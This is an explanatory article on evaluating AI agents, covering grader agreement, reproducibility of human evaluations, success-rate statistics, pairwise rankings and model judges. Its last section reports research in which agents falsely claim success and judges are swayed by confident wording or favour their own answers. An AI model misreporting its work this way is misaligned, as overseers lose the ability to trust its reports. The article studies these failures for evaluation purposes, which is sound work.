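In Akkil and colleagues' study, two researchers reviewed each task independently and agreed 95.9% of the time, but the paper gives no kappa. If the figure comes from their test of OpenAI's Operator agent, and each researcher passed about 68.6% of its runs (Operator's overall score), chance agreement would be about 57% and kappa about 0.9. For the original benchmark, *WebVoyager* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.7 among human graders before discussion.

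Clearer rules are the obvious explanation for this large improvement, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The agents and many of the tasks were different, and people who helped write a set of rules would probably agree on them more often than strangers would.

Operator's 68.6% is also well below the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Stricter grading may explain part of the gap, but Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, and OpenAI had removed some tasks without saying which and did not disclose how it graded the rest.

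Clear rules can also make graders agree on something that users don't care about. Under one such rule, an agent fails if it finds a suitable vegetarian lasagna recipe on the wrong website, even though a user who only wants a recipe would pass it. Two graders can apply this rule almost without error. Akkil and colleagues defend it, arguing that companies often restrict agents to approved sites.

### When more than one answer is defensible

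Better wording removes many disagreements, but some questions remain open even when read carefully. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when graders must choose one answer to such a question. "Rating indeterminacy" means that a single grader may consider several answers correct. This differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each grader has one answer and the answers conflict.

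Suppose the shop asks 100 managers to pass or fail the refund run, and 60 pass it. Perhaps 60 consider a pass the only defensible verdict and 40 consider a fail the only one. Or perhaps 20 insist on a pass and the other 80 consider both verdicts defensible and choose between them by a mental coin toss, which also produces 60 passes. In general,

share passing = share who accept only a pass + f × share who accept either

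where f is the chance that someone who accepts either verdict picks a pass. In the first case the sum is 0.60 + 0, and in the second it is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80. The shop sees only the total. In the first case its managers are deeply divided, and in the second nobody objects to a pass.

Guerdan and colleagues proved that researchers can infer the full set of answers each grader would accept from forced single choices, but only if the instructions explain what to do when several answers seem right. A "maybe" option with clear instructions would meet this condition.

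The usual way to choose a model grader is to collect one forced answer per item from each human, combine the answers into a single correct label for each item, and pick the model that matches these labels most often. But a human and a model may both consider a comment borderline and then pick different sides when forced, so that they appear to disagree. How to treat borderline comments may also be a decision for whoever uses the grades. A website that filters toxic comments may want to remove everything that could reasonably be read as toxic, whichever side a grader would pick.

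Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. Each model rated each item ten times by choosing a single answer and ten times by selecting every answer that could reasonably apply. The researchers ranked the models by several measures of agreement with human ratings. They then checked how well the top model under each measure decided which outputs to filter and estimated how common a property was.

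On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, when everyone had to choose a single answer. Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight under forced choice, but first when the comparison used all the answers that graders would accept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's. In a task on the fluency of summaries, the judge selected using a forced-choice measure misestimated the share of fluent summaries by a further 28 percentage points.

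These results depend on an assumption about people, because the existing datasets contained only forced human answers. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to model which other answers people would have accepted. For each task, they used a single probability that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had observed in the models. The 30% figure therefore holds under plausible assumptions about people, but nobody has yet confirmed it by asking them. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger, because the models did differ widely in how they resolved borderline cases. On fluency, the estimated probability ranged from 0.10 for one model to 0.53 for another.

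Evaluators can fix this fairly easily by defining the task fully or letting graders select every defensible answer, though selecting several answers may take graders more effort. If evaluators already have forced answers, they can collect both forced and multiple-selection answers for a small sample. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items worked nearly as well as complete data. The shop could give its managers a third option, "the guidelines support either verdict", and send runs marked that way to whoever is responsible for the refund policy.

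### Repeating published human evaluations

Agreement within one group of graders doesn't show that a new group would reach the same result. The ReproHum project tested this by having laboratories repeat published human evaluations from natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Most of these evaluations concern short texts, such as summaries, which are simpler to grade than an agent's run.

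The first obstacle was finding out what the original researchers had done. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues began with 177 papers, of which 116 were suitable. Fewer than 5% of those were repeatable from public information, and in 59 of them it was unclear how many people had taken part. The team wrote to the researchers behind all 116, received 45 replies and learned enough to go further with 20. After more questions, they had full details for experiments in 15 papers, or 13% of the suitable ones. The most common reason researchers gave for being unable to help was that they had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files.

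The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five, some serious enough to make a repeat pointless. It then changed its plan, correcting and standardising experiments before repeating them.

By 2025 the project and its partners had results for 26 evaluations, each covering one quality such as fluency. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the scores varied between each original evaluation and its repeats, measured as the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. It classes values up to about 10 as good, up to about 30 as medium and anything higher as poor. On that scale, 8 evaluations were good, 13 medium and 5 poor. The typical published evaluation may well be less reproducible, because these 26 were among the few with enough information to repeat.

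A repeated evaluation can produce different scores and still rank the systems in the same order, so the project also checked the order of each pair of systems. These examples come from the 2025 results and from Belz and Thomson's *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (2024).

| Question for the graders | Graders in each repeat | Pairwise results confirmed |
|---|---|---|
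| Which of two paraphrases is closer in meaning to the original? | 120 and 120 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| How do three fact-checking explanations rank for coverage? | 3 and 3 | 3 of 3 in one, 1 of 3 in the other |
| How informative is this meeting summary, from 1 to 5? | 4 and 4 | 12 of 21 in one, 18 of 21 in the other |
| Which of two texts is more fluent, or are they equal? | 96 and 90 | 2 of 4 in both repeats |
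| Does this scientific definition contain an error? | 2 (one repeat) | 1 of 3 |

A single repeat of a human evaluation can therefore mislead. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated an evaluation of fact-checking explanations, and their results supported the original conclusions. A second laboratory confirmed only one of the three comparisons. Both teams also recalculated the original scores from the raw responses, and their results differed from the published scores and from each other.

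Results tended to vary less when evaluations had more graders or offered three or fewer possible answers. They varied by an average of 16% when graders compared texts with each other, and 23% when they rated texts one at a time. It is hard to say which of these features matters most, because there were only 26 evaluations and several of the features often occurred together. The fluency study's results varied even with at least 90 people in each repeat, so having many graders doesn't guarantee consistent results.

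### How far people are a gold standard

Researchers often call human judgment the gold standard and use it to check automatic graders. Belz, Thomson and colleagues point out in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that researchers almost never test whether repeating a human evaluation would give the same results. If it wouldn't, a model grader that matches those results agrees only with one group of people on one occasion.

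The claim holds best where human judgment defines success. If the question is whether customers find a message clear, their judgment is the final test. The graders must then be customers rather than, say, fraud specialists, and there must be enough of them.

It fails where the answer doesn't depend on who is grading. If one manager believes that the identity check came before the refund, she has misread the log, and a program would do better. The scientific definitions in the table are similar, because a definition usually either contains an error or doesn't. The original pair of evaluators agreed on errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. The pair who repeated the study agreed on errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so at least one pair must have been wrong. When Belz and colleagues gave language models the same task, the models ranked the systems as the original pair had. The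 repeat is therefore more likely to be the outlier, though this doesn't prove it.

The managers' dispute over the refund is neither of these. Outvoting one of them would produce a verdict but hide a decision that the shop has to make.

Showing each grader the other's reasons and evidence often reveals whether a disagreement comes from error or from a difference of judgment. A grader who overlooked a line in the log will change her mind. If both know all the facts and still disagree, the difference is one of judgment, and more reading won't resolve it. This only works if the graders wrote down their reasons.

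### Why the same verdict is hard to obtain again

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note that identical experiments can give different results because different people took part, as well as because of poor practice. In one ReproHum repeat, five new graders judged the readability of questions and answers written for children's stories. They ranked the systems in the same order as the original five graders but marked all of them lower, with the best automatic system falling from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5. An evaluator who compared a new system's score from the second group with an old system's score from the first would have underrated the new one.

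Groups also differ in how readily they call something a tie. In the fluency study, the original participants judged 40% of one set of comparisons equal, while participants in the two repeats judged 23% and 32% equal. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, who ran the 23% repeat (*ReproHum #0927-03*), had access to neither the original pool of participants nor the original participants' individual responses, so they had little way to find out why.

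Even one person's grading varies over time. Someone who has spent the day reading long transcripts will probably miss more by the evening. Grading in random order spreads those lapses over all the systems, but ReproHum could not always find out whether the original researchers had done this. Having someone grade the same run twice is a way to check their consistency, but a second grading soon after the first may only test their memory, and a longer wait gives their standards time to drift.

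The guidelines may have changed too. If the shop adds its sentence about late identity checks in March, a pass from February and a fail from April may both be correct under the rules at the time. Someone who finds the two verdicts later needs the dated guidelines and the graders' reasons to tell whether the rule changed, a grader made a mistake or two managers judged the case differently.

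## Statistical scoring: verdicts about rates, comparisons and rankings

The shop needs many runs and some arithmetic to find out how often its agent pays before checking identity. Dated guidelines and written reasons can explain why two managers graded a run differently, but they don't measure that rate. People use "statistical scoring" to mean measuring a rate this way, and also for three other procedures, each with its own kind of evidence.

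| Method | Evidence | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | One message and a reference message | How closely the wording matches |
| Success rate | Verdicts on repeated runs | How often the agent succeeds |
| Controlled comparison | Outcomes with and without some form of help | How much difference the help makes |
| Ranking from votes | Choices between pairs of replies | Which version people prefer |

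### Text similarity

A text-similarity metric compares an output with a reference text written in advance. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference. It runs from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The usual version calculates this share separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference.

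Suppose the shop's reference message is "Your refund of $40 will reach your card in five days" and the agent writes "Your refund of $40 will reach your card in five hours". Ten of the agent's 11 words match, as do nine of its ten pairs, eight of its nine triples and seven of its eight sequences of four:

BLEU = (10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.89

That is a high score for a message that gives the customer the wrong date. The correct message "Expect the $40 back on your card within five days" shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its basic BLEU score is 0. ROUGE, a related family of metrics, mainly measures how much of the reference reappears in the output. The single-word version finds 10 of the reference's 11 words in the wrong message and only 5 in the correct one.

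Embedding metrics are less literal. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Because embeddings allow for synonyms, the correct paraphrase would probably score much higher. But the wrong message is about the same refund to the same card, so it would probably score well too.

OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service that the company is withdrawing, describes all three kinds of metric, with a pass threshold the user chooses. With BLEU, any threshold low enough to pass the correct paraphrase would also pass the message about five hours.

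The same thing happens with code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that programs that behaved wrongly often had higher BLEU scores than programs that worked. *VerilogEval* (2023), a test of code for designing chips, plotted the scores for two tasks and found no clear separation between correct and wrong solutions. Both benchmarks grade code by running tests instead. Text similarity may still help pick out unusual messages for someone to read, but it is a poor way to decide whether a message is true.

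### Success rates over repeated runs

Suppose the shop runs the refund task 20 times and the agent follows the full policy in 14 of them. The observed success rate is 70%, but another 20 runs might produce 12 successes or 17. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

The Wilson interval is a good choice for pass-or-fail results. If p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, it is

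[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 successes in 20 runs, this gives a success rate of about 48% to 85%. The agent might fail half the time or only one time in seven, and the shop would probably treat those two cases very differently.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Here it gives 50% to 90%. Its weakness is clearest when every run succeeds. For 20 successes in 20 runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

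Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on 80,000 simulated sets of between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because the true rates were generated under the same assumption, but it generally did at least as well as the simple formula in further tests with other distributions.

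All these intervals account only for random variation between runs. If the grader wrongly passes runs in which the agent paid before checking identity, more runs will give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Human labels on a sample of runs can help correct for the grader's errors.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

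pass@k = probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = probability that all k attempts succeed = p^k

If an agent's true success rate is 70%, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 97%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 34%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. One success is enough for a programmer with good tests, who can discard two bad attempts and keep the third. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k with customer service in mind, where a mistake such as sending a refund to an impostor can't be discarded.

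The shop doesn't know the true rate, and cubing the observed 70% overstates pass^3 on average, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains. The unbiased method takes every possible set of three runs from the 20 and calculates the share in which all three succeeded. That is 364 of 1,140 sets, or 32%. This estimate is very uncertain, since cubing the ends of the Wilson interval gives a range of 11% to 62%.

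When a test has several tasks, evaluators should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because pass^k can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. GPT-4o had an average success rate of 61% in Yao and colleagues' retail tests. If that rate had applied to every task, it would have passed eight runs in a row only 2% of the time. The actual figure was about 25%, because it solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

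The difference between the two measures can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Someone could fairly quote any of these numbers as the agent's success rate, so a reported score should include its value of k.

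### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

Running the refund task 20 times measures how reliably the agent handles that particular double charge, but even 2,000 runs would show very little about how it handles damaged goods.

The same applies to a whole benchmark. An evaluator may want to know the agent's true score on these exact tasks, or its score on all tasks of this kind. Repeated runs can make the first as precise as anyone likes. The second also depends on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu write the uncertainty in the second score as

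variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Running each task more times reduces only the variance within tasks. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which made the result look about three times as precise as it was.

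Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how pooling repeated runs affects the width of intervals, using 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. Pooling all the runs for one prompt made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, the intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as chance.

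Repetition helped so little because the models usually passed or failed a problem all five times. For the median model, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest running each problem two or three times as a pilot, then using the rest of the budget for more problems. However, they used a fairly low randomness setting, and repetition would help more on a benchmark with more borderline problems.

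An agent's score can vary quite a lot between runs, even on a fixed set of tasks. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran a whole benchmark ten times for each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's randomness to zero did not remove the variation. A gain of two or three points from a single run could therefore be luck.

Evaluators can also adapt the number of repeats to the results. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeats, and uses disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error. On a coding benchmark, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling with the same number of outputs for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

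Different tasks may still be near-copies of each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems generated from templates, with variants that change details such as names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten variants of each of ten templates it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only about half the time. A standard formula from survey research shows why:

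effective number of problems = number of problems / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same template. With m = 10 and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The same could happen to the shop if it turned ten old complaints into 100 test cases by changing names and amounts. The correlation was much lower for SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project are less alike. Forty tasks from only two projects gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

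Evaluators can correct for related tasks by treating all tasks from the same template as one unit, but this requires enough templates. Qiu found that with ten templates, resampling whole templates raised the share of intervals containing the true value only to 85%. Widening the intervals using a correlation from earlier results raised it to at least 93% for single-attempt scores. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual correction fails on small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for how tasks are grouped.

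### Effects that exist only against a comparison group

The shop can test whether a new version of the agent is better by running both versions on the same tasks and comparing them task by task, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Milletarì and Kundu did this with a Qwen model before and after further training. Its success rate on 104 booking tasks rose from 53.4% to 62.7%. Each rate had a standard error of more than three points, but the standard error of the 9.3-point gain was only 1.1 points.

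An AI agent can start the same task again with no memory of the first attempt, but a person can't unlearn a laboratory technique, so a test of whether AI helps people usually needs two groups. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The concern was that language models might help novices acquire skills that could be used to make dangerous viruses.

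An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet without the models. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen for low risk. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

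The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

No single participant's run could have shown an effect in either direction. If someone with a model completes all three tasks, a grader can confirm that she succeeded, and her chat log may contain good advice, but neither establishes that she would have failed without the model, since five people succeeded without one. The effect is the difference between a person's outcomes with and without a model, and each person has only one of those outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the results of the group without models can be used to estimate how the other group would have done without them.

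Completions were so rare that two more in the group with models would have put it ahead. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the lower rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

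The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by a quarter, had no effect or more than doubled it. A fivefold increase looks unlikely for these tasks and participants. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so a new trial would have to confirm the result. The trial ended in August 2025 and didn't test later models.

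### Rankings from pairwise votes

People often find it easier to choose between two replies than to give either of them a score. In a pairwise vote, someone reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians, turns many such votes into a ranking by giving each system a strength, s:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two equally strong systems each win half the time. A strength difference of 0.5 gives the stronger system a 62% chance of winning. Only differences in strength affect these chances, so the evaluator can set one system's strength to zero. A program then searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

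Suppose managers prefer version A of the refund agent to version B in 62 of 100 votes, and B to C in 62 of another 100. A is then about 1.0 stronger than C, and the model predicts that A would win 73% of votes between them, even though nobody has compared them. This prediction assumes that one number can describe each version. But managers may prefer A's warmth to B's brevity, B's brevity to C's detail, and C's detail to A's warmth, and no set of strengths can represent that circle of preferences.

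The votes are a sample too. The Wilson interval for 62 wins in 100 votes is 52% to 71%, which corresponds to a difference in strength of 0.09 to 0.89. This interval is too narrow if ten managers cast ten votes each, because votes from the same manager reflect the same tastes. If a language model casts the votes, its inconsistency adds noise.

Rankings based on test scores have the same weakness. When Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models by pass rate and calculated the uncertainty correctly, they could not reliably tell apart the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs.

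A high rank also doesn't mean a system is good enough to use. Version A could win every vote and still pay before checking identity, if the other versions do too. If the managers see only the closing messages, they may well prefer the one that promises the money today.

### Getting the same number again

The same data and code should return the same number if the random steps are also fixed. Zhou and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing results. The computer generates these draws from a starting number called a seed. Five of the 50 seeds they tried gave 13 unresolved pairs instead of 12.

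The choice of which participants to analyse can matter more. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. The P value was 0.059, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, it was 0.025, which is below the conventional limit of 0.05. The analysis of all participants is safer, because access to a model may have affected who kept attending, and the remaining groups might then differ in other ways.

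Hong and colleagues also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts, and lowered the planned success threshold for one task because participants had received too little material to reach it. They made both changes before learning who had been in which group, so they could not choose them to favour a particular result. They had registered the main outcome before the trial began, and they published their analysis code.

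The shop should settle the following before it looks at any results:

| Decision | Rule for the refund agent | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling plan | 50 unrelated complaints, three runs each | Fifty variants of five complaints pass for 50 tasks |
| Exclusions | A run that times out counts as a failure | Dropping two timeouts turns 14 of 20 (70%) into 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 150 runs, whatever the results | Someone stops when the score looks good |
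| Code | Keep the analysis script and its library versions | A different formula turns 48–85% into 50–90% |
| Seed | Store the seed with the script | A borderline comparison changes sides |

The stopping rule is easy to overlook, but it can make a reported pass rate misleading even when every verdict is correct and the script runs perfectly. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time has a 41% chance of passing more runs than it fails in a fixed set of 20. If the evaluator can stop as soon as passes outnumber failures, with a limit of 20 runs, the chance of ending with a majority of passes rises to 82%.

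A new sample can give a different number even if all five decisions stay the same, and the interval indicates roughly how large a difference to expect. How much others can check also depends on what the researchers publish. Zhou and colleagues released their code and the pass-or-fail results, so anyone can recalculate the intervals, but nobody outside the team can re-grade the runs because the team did not release the programs that the models wrote.

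## Model graders: how a language model reaches a verdict and how often it is right

Unlike a word search, a support manager can see that "it will be there today" gives the customer the wrong date, but she needs several minutes to read each transcript. A model grader, or judge, should be able to read transcripts as a manager does, at close to a program's speed and price. Its accuracy depends a good deal on the contents of its prompt and the wording of the question.

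### One grading call

A grading call starts from a template that contains the rubric, instructions for the reply, and gaps for whatever changes from run to run. For the refund run, a program fills the gaps with the customer's complaint and the agent's closing message. It can also add the tool log, a summary of the database after the run, or a reference answer written by a manager. The program then sends the text to the judge and searches the reply for the verdict.

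*AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents, includes a typical prompt template. The judge receives the task and the whole transcript, and must look for errors, explain its reasoning, and end its reply with TRUE or FALSE in double square brackets, which a program can easily find.

A reference answer makes the judge's work easier but needs a careful scoring rule. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the judge gives 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the two are "somewhat similar in meaning", and 0 otherwise. The pass threshold is 0.5. This grader might well pass a message that promises a refund in five hours when the reference says five days, because the two are somewhat similar in meaning.

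Sometimes the reply contains no usable verdict, because the judge reached its length limit or wrote "mostly correct" where the program expected a number. OpenAI's service scores any non-numeric reply as 0, so a grading fault counts against the agent. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to call several tools in parallel, flags such failures and leaves them unscored. That seems better, since someone can then rerun the judge.

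### The refund run graded twice

Suppose the shop gives a judge only the complaint and the agent's closing message, and asks whether the agent handled the case properly. The judge might reply as follows without contradicting anything in the prompt: "The agent found the duplicate charge, refunded $40 and told the customer when to expect it. Pass."

The shop then gives the judge the policy and the tool log for the same run, and asks it to check each step. The judge might now reply, "The refund call comes before the identity check, and the policy requires the check first. Fail."

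*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this difference on a simulated support desk. A scripted agent first produced correct runs. Mohammadi then introduced one fault at a time, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, so the right verdict was always known. Four of the six kinds of fault left the closing message unchanged.

A judge built on Qwen2.5 14B, a small model, saw only the request and the closing message. It failed between 34% and 76% of the runs with these hidden faults, depending on the kind. That looks like partial detection, but the judge's prompt was identical with and without the fault, and it failed the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore uses a measure that subtracts those false alarms:

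paired discrimination = share of faulty runs failed − share of their correct originals failed

For the hidden faults, this score was zero. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it gave a failing grade to all 200 runs with hidden faults and to none of 100 correct runs, a score of 1.00. The subtraction matters for graders such as Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that failed 99% of the faulty runs but also every correct one.

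The wording of the question also affected the verdicts. When the 14B judge saw all the steps but was asked to judge only the closing message, its score on the hidden faults fell to 0.69. It still caught every refund the agent had made without the check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool.

The tool log did not help the judge much in catching false promises. Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to the closing message of each of 50 otherwise correct runs. The step-checking judge caught one of these sentences, an apology about a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one reply it went through all six steps, found them correct and approved a message about a subscription cancellation that appeared nowhere in the log. A judge like this would probably notice the shop's late identity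 check but could easily miss the promise of money "today". The shop could check the message in a separate call, though Mohammadi did not test that.

These numbers come from small models and artificial faults. In 60 further runs, a real model controlled the agent, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs. The step-checking judge caught only six of the 13. In the other seven, the agent had looked up the order, stopped there and sent a message that read like a resolution. A stronger judge might do better on those, but no judge can detect a fault that doesn't change the prompt it receives.

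### One score, two runs or separate criteria

The shop can ask the judge for a verdict on the whole run, either as a single score or as a pass or fail. This takes one call, but leaves the judge to decide how much a wrong date matters compared with a late identity check. The shop can also show the judge two runs and ask which is better but, as with people's votes, the winner may still have broken the policy.

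A model grader can also give a separate verdict on each of several criteria. This shows which requirements the agent missed, but someone has to decide how to combine the verdicts. *ParaAgent*'s judge gives separate verdicts on the quality of an answer, on whether the tool results support its claims, and on whether those results are sufficient for the task. An answer with unsupported claims cannot earn a positive reward, however well it does otherwise.

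Splitting up the rubric might seem likely to make a judge more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested this and other elaborations on material that experts had already scored. They compared five designs:

- a single rubric, which puts the instructions, the scale and the answer in one prompt
- metaprompting, in which a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail
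- a list of items, in which the judge checks each required element in a separate call
- criteria decomposition, in which a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria
- prompt optimisation, in which a program called DSPy searches for the wording with the lowest error on synthetic examples

The material consisted of 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 biology answers and 70 logs of agents trying to order DNA. The table gives the average gap (lower is better) between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts', normalised so that the different scales are comparable.

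| Design | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

In the report's comparison of designs across five models and four sets of material, the single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of 20 combinations and tied for lowest in another, but many of the gaps were within the margin of error. The report's headline claim is stronger, that a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares GPT-4.1 and similar models with weaker judges that used the same single rubric, so it is mostly evidence for using a better model.

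The main exception was the biology test, where some questions had up to 22 required items. All three smaller models did better with a separate call for each item, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. They think metaprompting may add noise, and that prompt optimisation probably fitted its synthetic examples too closely to work well on real answers.

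Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. That seems sensible, since a more elaborate design costs more and is worth using only if it agrees better with expert scores. However, they tested no reasoning models, so their ranking of the designs may not hold for current judges. Whichever design is best, using a model instead of a person saves a lot of time and money. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in about ten seconds for $0.19, while a nonexpert took five hours and cost $300. GPT-4.1's scores were also slightly closer to the experts', though only three nonexperts graded the essays.

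### Common errors and the usual remedies

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position in the prompt. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces this finding to early research on model graders in 2023, which also reported a bias towards longer answers and towards answers the judge wrote itself. The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders, at twice the cost, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

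A model grader can treat length as thoroughness, so it may score three warm paragraphs with the wrong delivery date above one correct sentence. Telling the grader to ignore length is easy but may not work. It is safer to ask it whether the message contains each required fact or, when ranking systems, to adjust the results statistically for differences in length.

A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because those answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes taking questions the judge answered wrongly and measuring how much more often it favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Without this comparison, mistakes the judge makes because a question is hard can look like self-preference.

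*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made little difference to this bias, and revealing them reduced it by about 8%. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias.

A better remedy is to use a judge from another developer, or a panel of judges that do not grade their own answers. This may not remove the bias entirely, since *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

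When a model grades an agent, its most serious error may be accepting the agent's own account of what it did. Advani tested five judge models, all from 2024 or 2025, on a mix of successful support runs and failed runs in which the agent claimed success. The judges worked under five different prompts, including one that removed the closing message, one that supplied a checklist, and one that told the judge to go through the transcript turn by turn.

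Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best result from any judge under any prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that this judge rated most suspicious, they would find 13% of the false claims, barely more than by picking runs at random. If they instead reviewed the 10% rated most suspicious by a simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, they would find 72%.

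Confident wording seems to be much of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs with words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than runs in which the agent admitted failure. The gap appeared whether or not the agent had completed the task. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't solve the problem.

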